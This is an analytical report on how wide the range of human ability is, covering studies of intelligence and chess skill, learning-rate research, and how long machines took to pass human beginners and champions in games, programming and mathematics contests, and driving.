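Researchers also measured the groups' chess skill differently. They used ratings for rated players but gave almost all the unrated ones a chess test, usually a set of problems. A child who is good at tests may do well on both the problems and the IQ test, which could make the correlation among children too high. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Bilalić and colleagues gave children a chess test of this kind, the results correlated at 0.80 with the points the children scored in school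 tournaments.

In 2007 Roland Grabner, Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer found a stronger link in adults, a correlation of 0.35 between full IQ and chess rating among about 90 Austrian tournament players. The same researchers had found no significant correlation in an earlier study of 47 adults, but a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.35 about one time in three.

The more serious doubt concerns who took part. The researchers recruited players by announcing at clubs and tournaments that participants could learn about their own intelligence and personality. Ericsson suspected that respected players with high IQs were keener to volunteer. The statistician Wiesend (2022), in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, read the individual results off a published graph and found two clusters of numerical IQ scores, around 98 and 126. Wiesend concludes that the correlation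 is an artefact of who volunteered.

Two clusters don't prove that volunteering created a false correlation. That would happen only if volunteering depended on ability and chess skill together, for example if strong players who expected a low IQ stayed away while weak players who expected one did not. This is possible, since a master may be more embarrassed by a low score, but Wiesend has no data on the people who didn't volunteer. His graph does show that players with numerical IQs of 130 or more had ratings from far below average to master level, so a high numerical IQ is not enough to make somebody a strong player.

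Bilalić and colleagues measured practice as well as intelligence, which most earlier studies had not done. They tested 57 children at school chess clubs in Oxfordshire, who had been playing for about four years. Practice had the most influence on chess skill, but intelligence still explained some of the differences after they controlled for practice. Among the 23 best players, who took part in national and international competitions, the correlation between IQ and chess skill was −0.51, against 0.29 among the other children. The brighter members of this elite group had practised less, which the researchers think explains the negative correlation.

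They also cite a German study in which young experts with a better memory for digits were worse at remembering chess positions. The correlation was stronger than −0.70 among the experts but positive among novices. The negative correlation is more likely to come from how the groups were formed than from a good memory making children worse at remembering chess positions.

### Narrow groups weaken correlations

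Many people who are bad at chess give it up. Bilalić and colleagues point out that this leaves established players more alike in intelligence and motivation than beginners are. This range restriction weakens the correlation between intelligence and chess skill, even if intelligence matters just as much as before.

Suppose ability and skill correlate at 0.50 among everyone who starts chess, and that both have a variance of 1. Ability then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in skill, and everything else for 0.75. Now suppose that the people who remain are only half as spread out in ability. Halving a standard deviation divides the variance by four, so ability now contributes 0.0625. If everything else still contributes 0.75, the total is 0.8125 and ability's share is 7.7%. The square root of this gives a correlation of about 0.28. An extra point of ability still brings as much extra skill as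 it did before. For any true correlation *r*, the formula is:

correlation in the narrower group = *kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

Here *k* is the narrower group's standard deviation divided by the full group's. In the example, *k* is 0.5.

But chess players' abilities probably aren't restricted this much. In the five studies with a full IQ, the players scored higher than the general population but apparently varied just as much, with an average standard deviation of 14.8 compared with the population's 15. Their ratings varied less than usual, with an average standard deviation of 148 among the rated samples instead of the normal 200. Correcting for this with the same formula, using 200/148 for *k*, raises the correlation among rated players only from 0.14 to 0.19. So the narrow spread of ratings explains a little over a quarter of the difference between the correlations for rated and unrated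 players. Range restriction may matter more within small elite groups, but it can't make a positive correlation negative.

### How selection sets ability against practice

Choosing people for their skill can also create a negative relation between the causes of that skill. Imagine nine children who each score 1, 2 or 3 for ability and 1, 2 or 3 for practice, with one child for every combination. Ability and practice are unrelated in this group, and a child's skill is the sum of the two. A squad takes every child whose skill is at least 5, which leaves three:

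| Ability | Practice | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

The least able of the three children in the squad needed the maximum amount of practice to get in, while one of the two abler children got in with less. Ability and practice correlate at −0.5 within the squad, although they were uncorrelated among all nine children. Someone who studied only the squad might wrongly conclude that abler children generally practise less.

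This fits the negative relation between intelligence and practice in the Oxfordshire elite group, but it doesn't explain why the brighter children in that group were worse at chess. In the example, the correlation between ability and skill falls from 0.71 among all nine children to 0.50 in the squad. Selecting people only for their skill weakens that correlation without reversing it, at least in a simple additive model like this one.

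So something else must have contributed to the −0.51. Perhaps the brightest children had so many other interests that missing practice hurt their chess more than their intelligence helped it. Or perhaps parents entered bright children for national competitions at a lower standard of play, so that intelligence itself helped a child get into the group. Chance may also have contributed, because with 23 children the 95% interval runs from −0.75 to −0.14. The result is weak evidence that intelligence makes people worse at chess.

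The same problem also appears in a larger dispute about early talent. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) review data on 34,839 leading adult scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They report that the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten are nearly 90% different people. Among top adults, the very best had usually done worse when young than those just below them, and had practised their own discipline less and other disciplines more.

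The 90% figure makes early success seem less informative than it is, because it is a percentage of everyone in either group. In sport, 18% of international juniors reached the same level as adults, and 28% of international adults had reached it as juniors, yet the two groups still differ by nearly 90%. If two lists of ten chess players share two names, 16 of the 18 people on them, or 89%, appear on only one. The 90% figure therefore seems to mean that about two in ten of the best under-14s reach the adult top ten. If 100,000 children play seriously, a randomly chosen one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting there, so the best under-14s are about 2,000 times as likely to do so. In a post excerpted on Bubbles, a blog aggregator, Alex Dimakis similarly accuses the researchers of neglecting base rates.

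Critics also attribute the negative relation between early and adult performance to selection. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compares this to short basketball players seeming to do well in the NBA. A short man gets into the league only if he is exceptional in other ways, so comparing NBA players would be a bad way to find out whether height helps. The Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025) quotes Michel Nivard's reply that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relation.

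Nivard's explanation is plausible but incomplete. As with the nine children, selecting people only for their adult performance would weaken the relation without reversing it. The relation can reverse if early success also keeps people in the group. For example, an academy may keep supporting a former child star at a level where other players would have quit, while a player without that support stays only by becoming outstanding. Güllich and colleagues may still be right that breadth helps people reach the very top, but their comparison can't show that early success or early specialization holds anyone back.

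### Does practice replace ability?

Ericsson had a different explanation for the weak correlations among experts. He thought that ability helps beginners, who have to work everything out, but that experts gradually acquire skills that let them do without it. A master recognizes a familiar pattern where a beginner has to calculate, so calculating ability should matter less as players improve. Ackerman (2013) calls Ericsson's view the most extreme current case for nurture, and says science has discredited the extremes on both sides. But this particular claim is reasonable, and it predicts the drop in the correlation from 0.32 in young players to 0.11 in adults.

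The opposite possibility is that ability multiplies the effect of practice, so that able people learn more from each hour. Suppose two players both start at a rating of 800 after their first hour and improve according to this formula:

rating = 800 + *a* × log₁₀(hours of practice)

The abler player has an *a* of 300 and the other has an *a* of 200. After 100 hours they are rated 1400 and 1200, and after 10,000 hours they are rated 2000 and 1600. The gap has doubled from 200 points to 400, whereas it would have shrunk if practice replaced ability.

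In this example, the less able player needs 10,000 hours to reach 1600, while the abler one needs about 460. The abler player gains rating points only 1.5 times as fast, but needs about a twentieth of the time because each further gain of the same size takes several times as many hours as the last. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a large difference in the hours people need to reach master level could come from a fairly small difference in how well they learn.

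When ability and practice multiply, the gap also can't be split into fixed shares due to each. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 200 points after 100 hours of practice and 400 after 10,000, and would produce none without any practice.

*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) tracked the half-yearly ratings of the Austrian players from the 2007 study between 1994 and 2016, and measured practice by the number of tournament games they played each year. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and kept their skill better in old age. This favours the view that intelligence multiplies the benefits of practice over the view that practice replaces intelligence. The University of Graz quotes Grabner as saying that players with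 high numerical intelligence are better at calculating moves, but adds that such intelligence is no substitute for practice.

Wiesend rejects the study, partly because the players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, and reasoning ability declines with age. This objection is fairly weak, because an IQ compares people with others their own age, so it doesn't fall merely because everybody slows down. The use of tournament games is a bigger problem. They leave out study and coaching, and players who are improving may enter more tournaments because they are winning.

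Wiesend's main objection is that the model treated each player's roughly 20 observations as if they came from separate people. To see how much this matters, he applied the model to 90 players from a German database, and ratings appeared to rise considerably with the number of games played. When he let each player have an individual curve, playing more games made a moderate difference in childhood and adolescence and none in adulthood. The original result may therefore reflect lasting differences between players rather than an effect of practice.

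This is a good reason to distrust the size and apparent certainty of the effects that Vaci and colleagues report. But the German database contains no IQ scores, so Wiesend couldn't test whether intelligent players gain more from practice. He sent his criticism to the journal, which rejected it and left the paper unchanged.

Studies of ordinary jobs also count against the idea that experience replaces ability. Burgoyne and colleagues cite findings that general mental ability predicts performance just as well among experienced workers as among new ones. They add that this may depend on the task, and that experts may be able to do without much ability in chess but not in fast-changing activities such as sight-reading music.

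A weak correlation among adults does not rule out multiplication either. If less able children improve slowly, most of them will quit, and those still playing at 30 will be the ones who practised unusually hard or had excellent coaches. They may play as well as their more able rivals, and a study of the two groups would find that intelligence hardly matters. To distinguish multiplication from replacement, researchers would have to test children before they learn chess and keep track of those who quit.

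## Do differences between people shrink when everyone gets the same training?

Chess players decide for themselves how much to practise and when to give up, so their ratings reflect those decisions as well as ability. A better test would be to give a group of people the same lessons for the same number of hours and measure their skill before and after. The gaps between people should shrink if they came mostly from unequal training, and grow if some people learn much faster than others.

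Even then, the answer can depend on how we measure a gap. Suppose two students start at 55% and 75% correct on a kind of algebra problem, and twenty rounds of practice bring them to 88.1% and 94.8%:

| Measure of the gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in correct answers | 20 points | 6.7 points |
| Difference in log odds | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One student's mistakes divided by the other's | 1.8 | 2.3 |

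Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Researchers use them because going from 95% to 97% correct is usually harder than going from 65% to 67%. The same practice narrowed the gap between the students, left it unchanged or widened it, depending on the row of the table.

Trained people's scores also almost inevitably converge when a task has a maximum score that is easy to reach. Nearly every adult who has drilled the multiplication tables gets them all right, so a test of the tables would show almost no difference between these adults, however much their abilities differed.

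### When practice makes people more alike

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in the 1980s that the effect of practice depends on the kind of task. General ability matters a great deal at first, because the learner has to work out what to do. If the task is consistent, so that the same signal always calls for the same response, the learner gradually stops having to think about it. General ability then matters less, and speed of perception and movement matter more. If the task keeps changing, the learner always has something new to work out, so general ability stays important.

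A made-up example shows how practice could shrink the differences between people. Two clerks sort forms, and each needs two seconds per form to move their hands. At first, one also needs eight seconds to think and the other needs four, so they take ten and six seconds per form. Practice cuts both clerks' thinking time to a tenth, so they now take 2.8 and 2.4 seconds. The slower clerk used to take 67% longer than the faster one and now takes 17% longer. If the forms changed every day, much of the thinking time would remain, and so would much of the gap.

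On Ackerman's account, chess should fall between these cases, because a master recognizes many patterns immediately but still has to calculate in positions nobody has seen before. This fits the evidence that the correlation between intelligence and chess skill is weaker in adults than in children but doesn't vanish. However, a correlation can weaken without people becoming more alike. If practice removed the differences due to general ability but exposed equally large differences in hand speed, the correlation would fall and the gaps would stay as wide as before.

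Fox and colleagues (1996) took twins who had grown up apart and trained them to keep a pointer on a moving target. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so comparing the two kinds gives an estimate of how much of the variation in performance is associated with genetic differences. That proportion was already high at the start and rose with practice. We would expect this if equal training removes differences in earlier experience, as in the model at the start of the report.

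Genes can account for a larger share of the differences between people even as those differences shrink, so the result doesn't show that the twins became less alike. Suppose genetic differences contribute 6 units of variance before practice and everything else contributes 4, and that practice reduces these to 4 and 1. The genetic share would rise from 60% to 80%, but the total variance would halve and the standard deviation would fall by 29%.

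Mosing and colleagues (2014) studied music practice in Swedish twins. People who had practised more did better on tests of telling apart melodies, rhythms and pitches, but within pairs of identical twins, the twin who had practised more did no better. Genetic differences also accounted for part of how much people practised. The link between practice and musical ability therefore seems to come largely from genes that affect both. This is a serious problem for any study that treats hours of practice as a matter of upbringing or choice.

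But the tests measured hearing, and most musicians practise in order to play. If one twin has played the violin for ten years and the other has never held one, we would expect the first to play better. The study shows that training may barely change a basic ability, even when it greatly improves the skills built on it.

### Do students learn at the same speed?

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues made the strongest recent case for similar learning speeds in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They analysed 27 sets of records from educational software, with about 1.3 million attempts at problems by nearly 7,000 students. The courses ranged from elementary school to college and covered mathematics, science, language and computing. For every attempt, the records showed which skill the problem required and whether the student got it right first time. The researchers fitted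 this model:

log odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The starting level and the learning rate each vary by student and by skill. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarize what the model found. A typical student got about 65% right at the first attempt, gained 0.09 log odds with each further attempt, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. To compare the two kinds of difference between students, one can ask how many attempts students at the 25th and 75th percentiles need to reach 80%:

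| Students differ only in | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 13 attempts | 4 attempts |
| Learning rate | 8 attempts | 7 attempts |

Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that students start and end in different places but progress at the same rate. The article concluded that anyone can learn anything with good exercises and some effort, even without raw talent. If this were true of learning in general, it would be strong evidence that the human range is narrow.

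The comparison between the two rows partly reflects how short the practice was. Students at the two percentiles differ by 0.83 log odds in starting level and by 0.018 per attempt in learning rate. A fast learner who starts low will catch up with a slow learner who starts high after 0.83/0.018, or about 46 attempts. By then, a typical student in the model gets 99% right, so hardly anyone in these courses practises a single skill long enough for learning speed to matter. In chess, where people practise for thousands of hours without reaching a ceiling, a small difference in learning speed could matter more than starting level.

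It's also unclear whether the difference in speed is small. The gap of 0.018 is a fifth of the average rate, 0.09. If the two percentiles are equally far from the average, their rates are 0.081 and 0.099, so the faster rate is about 1.2 times the slower one. Justin Skycak, who writes about mathematics teaching, claims in *Learning Rate Differences Exist* that the study found a twofold difference, but the typical figures that Lee and colleagues report don't support this.

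Still, 1.2 is probably too low. When the model has few attempts from a student, it pulls its estimate for that student towards the average, which makes students look more alike than they are. In one set of algebra records, where half the students had made seven attempts or fewer, the estimates barely differed between students. The model also estimates a standard deviation for the whole group, which doesn't shrink in this way and is typically 0.025. On a normal curve, that puts the 25th and 75th percentiles at about 0.073 and 0.107, a ratio of 1.5. Students two standard deviations above and below the average would learn at 0.14 and 0.04, a ratio of 3.5. These ratios are rough because they combine typical values from different courses. But 3.5 is at least as large as most of Wechsler's ratios, and Wechsler compared people further from the middle.

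Students usually get a lecture or something to read before the first exercise. This problem with the starting level seems more serious to me than any of these arithmetical ones.

 

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that the model counts everything a student knows at the first exercise as prior knowledge. Suppose two students who know nothing about fractions hear the same lesson. Afterward, one can solve 75% of the problems and the other 55%, and both then improve at the same rate. By the model's measure, they learn equally fast and differ only in where they started, even though the first learned more from the lesson. Nobody knows how much of the starting gap arises this way, because the records begin after the lesson.

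### Which attempts count?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the result depends on which attempts go into the model. The students had no fixed amount of practice, and the number of attempts at one skill ranged from a handful to several hundred. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so slow learners make more attempts. A few long runs of practice can then make up most of the data. In one online college course, 16% of the runs accounted for 80% of the attempts.

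The researchers first reproduced the original findings on 26 of the 27 sets of records. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 sets. The spread in starting level hardly changed, but the spread in learning rate typically rose by 118%. In nine sets they could also analyse short and long runs separately. In all nine, the spread in learning rate was larger in the short runs, typically more than three times as large.

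Part of the reason may be that people learn quickly at first and then level off, while the model fits a straight line. Suppose one student gains 2 log odds in the first ten attempts, another gains 1, and neither improves after that. Averaged over ten attempts, their rates are 0.2 and 0.1 per attempt. Averaged over a hundred, they are 0.02 and 0.01, so the difference looks ten times smaller even though one student learned twice as much as the other.

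This can't be the whole explanation, because it would raise the average rate as much as the spread, and the average typically rose by only 18%. Lee and colleagues don't decide between the possible causes or claim that the larger spread is the true one. Short runs are also a selected group, since they include students who mastered the skill at once and students who gave up.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali report strong support for the original finding in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. They work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring program MATHia, and used records from more than 15,000 MATHia students. The larger sample makes it less likely that the result was a fluke, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the statistical model hides differences in how fast students learn.

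So the study is good evidence that students in the same course start far apart and that most improve with practice. It is weak evidence that people in general learn at nearly the same speed, partly because college students have already passed through years of selection, and the slowest learners may never have enrolled.

### Odd ones out

Laboratory puzzles are useful here because hardly anybody has practised them. Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, showed 60 college students pictures of three objects at a time. The students had to press the panel with the correct object, and a green light came on when they were right. Nobody told them the rule, which was to choose the odd one out. They finished once they got nine of the last ten right.

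The puzzle had six versions, each given to ten students. In an easy version, two objects were identical and the third differed from them in one respect. Eight of the ten students finished in nine trials, the fewest possible. In the hardest version, the two matching objects shared only one property. For example, a student might see a small red cube, a large red ball and a medium blue cone, where only colour identifies the odd one. Half the students needed about 24 trials or more, and three of the ten still hadn't finished after 65.

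With the same instructions and feedback, similar students looked almost equal on one puzzle and very different on the other. Some of the gap on the hard puzzle may be luck, since a student who happens to try the right rule first will finish early. But the experiment shows that equal training doesn't guarantee equal results, even on a task that takes minutes to learn.

The LessWrong comparison of humans with monkeys and chimpanzees, described at the start of the report, used this kind of puzzle. Its figures probably come from an experiment that Strong, Drash and Hedges published in 1968. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) describes that experiment, which used problems like Noble and Thomas's hardest version. Only subjects who had already learned simpler oddity problems succeeded. If this is the right source, the monkeys' 1,470 trials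 came on top of earlier training, and the figures leave out everyone who failed.

The ratios also depend on how the researchers counted trials. To pass, a subject had to get 90% right in two consecutive sessions of 30 trials. If the counts include those sessions, 60 of the best humans' 138 trials only confirmed that they had learned the rule. Subtracting those 60 trials from both groups' counts means the children needed nine times as many trials as the best humans (700 against 78), instead of 5.5 times as many.

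Other experiments with the same kind of puzzle gave very different numbers from the forum's. In a 1961 study by Irwin Bernstein, every ape beat every monkey: apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060, whereas the forum's figures make chimpanzees only 11% faster than monkeys. Noble and Thomas's students typically needed about 24 trials on the hardest version, a sixth of the forum's figure for the best humans. The students had an easier target, and they knew from the start that one of the three objects was correct, which a monkey has to discover from where the food is.

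The human groups differ in earlier learning as well as in age. An adult has had many more years of sorting things than a four-year-old and can put the rule into words. Noble and Thomas note that people get better at these puzzles with both age and experience. In *Children's Performance on "Animal Tests" of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) tested children aged 16 to 102 months and adults with wordless procedures designed for monkeys. This at least removes the advantage of spoken instructions. To learn about the human range, researchers would have to compare people of the same age who had the same training.

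### Training far beyond the old range

Untrained scores can be very misleading, as with the monkeys that succeeded only after earlier training, and the effect can be more dramatic in people. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained the student who learned to remember 79 digits. That is more than six times the best score in the untrained psychology class of 1921, a far larger gap than any between the students in that class.

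He did it by grouping the digits into familiar patterns, such as running times, much as a chess master groups pieces. His memory for letters stayed ordinary, so the training improved his skill at this task, not his memory in general. We also can't tell from the experiment how far apart people would be if everyone practised for 200 hours. If some reached 79 digits and others stopped at 20, training would have widened the range, even though all of them would be far above the untrained champion.

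Reading is a better case because whole populations have been trained in it. Mass schooling taught most people to read within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Almost all of the old gap between readers and non-readers must therefore have come from unequal training.

People still differ in how well they read. Recognizing words in an alphabetic script is a fairly consistent task, since the same letters nearly always spell the same word, and with enough practice most people come to do it without effort. Understanding difficult texts is less consistent, because each one presents new ideas to work out. If Ackerman is right, general ability should continue to matter for understanding, and equal schooling will leave people much further apart in what they can understand than in whether they can read at all.

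## How long did machines take to cross the human range?

Learning experiments can show how far apart people are after the same training, but not how much engineering lies between a weak performance and a strong one. Writers on AI look for that in the history of machines. They use the *crossing time*, the time between machines matching human beginners at a task and surpassing the best human. AI Impacts has collected dates for several games:

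| Game | Machines match beginners | Machines match or pass the best human | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | about 20 years |

These histories made Alexander doubt Yudkowsky's line. In each, machines seem to have taken much longer than a month to cross the human range, though some of the dates are uncertain.

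### How good are the dates?

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957. AI Impacts couldn't find Moravec's source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950, and AI Impacts chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the human range.

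The end date is more certain. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Programs and people are rated in separate pools, but that matters less here than it did for Stockfish and Carlsen. Programs gained about 43 points a year (about 2,100 over 49 years), so an error of 100 points in the Swedish list would move the end date by little more than two years.

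The evidence for the draughts dates is weaker. In 1956 Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers its strength partly from a rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw it. Better evidence comes from a history of computer draughts, which reports that the program easily beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook won the championship when Marion Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Their six games before that had all been draws, so Chinook was roughly his equal at best.

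In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years of computer Go, because programs seldom played in human tournaments. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won all three games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By October DeepMind had a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If odds multiply as the Elo formula assumes, the October version was stronger than Ke Jie unless he could beat the May version more than 89% of the time. If he were that strong, he would have had at most about a 1 in 750 chance of losing all three games in May, so 2017 seems a safe date for when programs passed the best human player.

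Korzekwa (2020) bases the StarCraft start date on private discussions with people who write programs for the game. The end date comes from a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. That match was played in the sequel, StarCraft II, so the two dates belong to different games. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly accepts the complaint that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

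The date when machines passed beginner level is often uncertain, because researchers want to beat experts and few programs ever play beginners. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that programs for limit poker, a version of the game with fixed bet sizes, took 18 years to get from "better than average" in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015, but could not establish when they had passed a beginner.

### Why a long crossing time doesn't mean a wide range

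Machines can take a long time to cross the human range because it is wide or because they improve slowly:

crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast computers improve, how much effort people put into the problem, and how good their methods are. Suppose each doubling of computing speed adds 60 points to a chess program's rating, computers double in speed every two years, and better programming adds another 13 points a year. The program then gains 43 points a year, the historical average, and crosses the 2,100-point human range in 49 years. Crossing the same range would take 29 years if computers doubled in speed every year, and 75 if they doubled every four years.

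An average speed can also hide sudden changes in method. In the early 2010s the best Go programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals. Programs closed that gap in a few years, after DeepMind combined neural networks with search and spent far more on computing than earlier Go programmers could. StarCraft programmers started in 1998 with computers many thousands of times faster than those of 1957, so the shorter crossing time for StarCraft doesn't show that people are more alike at StarCraft than at chess.

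Comparing the crossing time with the time machines spent below and above the human range removes some of the effect of hardware. AI Impacts gives these figures, as of 2020:

| Game | First program to beginner | Beginner to best human | Above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years | at least 14 years |
| Draughts | 4 or 5 years | 38 years | 13 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | at least 3 years |

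On Yudkowsky's line, the stretch below the village idiot is much longer than the stretch from the village idiot to Einstein. In these games, the stretch below the human range was the shorter one. This is evidence for a wide human range, but it's weaker than it looks, because the first chess programs started well ahead of a chimpanzee. Their programmers gave them the rules and a perfect view of the board, which are most of what separates a beginner from an animal that can't play at all.

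The period for draughts ends in 2007, when researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best human may have been fairly close to perfect play, at least at avoiding defeat. Chess programs are still improving. Between 2006 and 2020 the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year before 2006. As far as one can tell from these ratings, chess programs' progress neither stalled nor sped up sharply when they reached the level of the best human.

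### Decades of research or hours of training

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero crossed the human range at chess in a single training run. It was given the rules, began with random moves, and became stronger than any human within a day by playing against itself. AI Impacts estimates its final rating at just below 3500, based on a small graph with unclear labels. Taken alone, this run went from beginner to champion even faster than Yudkowsky had imagined.

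AlphaZero crossed the human range at chess in hours, but other programs had reached beginner level about sixty years earlier. The 49 years that chess programs took to cross the range include the time researchers spent finding good methods and waiting for faster computers. AlphaZero's hours cover only the training of a finished method on thousands of specialised chips. The decades are the better guide to when machines will pass people at a task machines now do badly. But if developers already have a method that keeps working past human level, they need no new inventions to get from the bottom of the human range to the top, and the hours become more relevant.

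One number is for a field of research and the other is for one program, so chess has no single crossing time, even though the human players are the same in both cases.

### Language models in programming contests

Language models provide a newer test, since nobody built them to play one game. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, estimated how the company's models would rank on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates participants much as chess players are rated. The researchers simulated twelve contests held after the models' training data ended. A model could submit ten solutions to a problem and got credit if one of them passed every test. Contestants earn more points for speed, which favors a machine that can work on all the problems at once. To reduce this advantage, the researchers gave the model the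 median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, trained further for programming contests and given a special method for choosing answers | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the o3 figure nine months later. Chess programs, at their average rate of improvement, would take about 45 years to gain 1,916 points. Rating points in different contests aren't equivalent, but even if a Codeforces point were worth only a fifth of a chess point, chess programs would take nine years to make the same gain.

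Starting from GPT-4o makes the climb look more sudden than it was, because DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had already reached the 85th percentile, using a method that generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem. o3 had not crossed the whole human range either. It would only have ranked among the top 200 active participants, and the best people still solved more than 85% of the problems.

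In 2026 an OpenAI system beat the best human programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems in the algorithm division, though two took it hours, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to compete in that division a year earlier. In the other division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task, OpenAI narrowly lost to a human in 2025 but won by a wide margin in 2026. DeepMind announced the first AlphaCode in 2022, so language models seem to have gone from ordinary competitors to the top in about four years.

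Such results depend heavily on the rules. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the middle of the field. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, gives a similar example of a fairly small language model attempting the 2025 IOI problems. The model scored 130 points at first, 291 after further training on programming problems, and 468 when it could also repeatedly generate, test and revise its solutions. The gold threshold was 438. A larger system then attempted the 2026 problems under the contestants' time and submission limits. Ginsburg reports that it scored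 535 points, compared with 498 for the best human.

### The mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants under the age of 20 six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 a Google system solved four of them, enough for a silver medal, but needed two to three days. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold, while five people got full marks. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, and seven of the 666 human contestants also got one, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

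Organisers had very different roles in these results. Google's Demis Hassabis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified Google's 2025 solutions. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI apparently didn't enter the competition but worked on the published problems on its own, so the IMO couldn't verify its score. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's volunteer graders objects to any claim of official grading, because asking a few individual graders to check a solution is very different from going through channels the whole organisation endorses.

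Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that in 2026 the organisers graded only the Huawei and Xiaohongshu solutions. An investor announced perfect scores for four other models, but he had run the test himself and used AI agents as graders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough about their computing resources or number of attempts for an independent comparison.

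| Contest | AI result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI, 213 of 600 points | OpenAI, which entered live with the organisers' permission |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, behind only five of 330 people | OpenAI |
| ICPC World Finals 2025, for university teams | OpenAI, 12 of 12 problems | OpenAI, as The Decoder reports |
| IMO 2025 | Google, 35 of 42 points | IMO coordinators, according to Google |
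| IMO 2025 | OpenAI, 35 of 42 points | OpenAI |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 42 of 42 points | The organisers, according to the companies |
| AtCoder finals 2026 | OpenAI, first place | The organisers, who gave it two "humanity surrenders" awards |
| IOI 2026 | Ginsburg's system, 535 of 600 points | Ginsburg |

Even a perfectly checked score is hard to compare with the previous year's. The grader in *IMO 2025* notes that the exam's content changes a great deal from year to year. The IMO gold threshold fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, and the IOI threshold fell from 438 to 361. An IOI score of 400 would have missed gold in 2025 but won it in 2026. It is safer to compare machines with the people who took the same exam.

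A perfect score also doesn't show how far above the best students a machine might be. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, could measure much more improvement when it appeared in 2025, because the best models of the time could solve very few of the problems. But without human scores on the same problems, even a perfect score wouldn't show how long machines took to cross the human range.

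### Driving

Driving is an example from outside games and exams. In 2004 the American military's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none finished. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and Waymo, which runs many of them, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. If Waymo is right, driverless cars took about twenty years to go from much worse than a human beginner to safer than the average driver, at least on the roads where its taxis operate.

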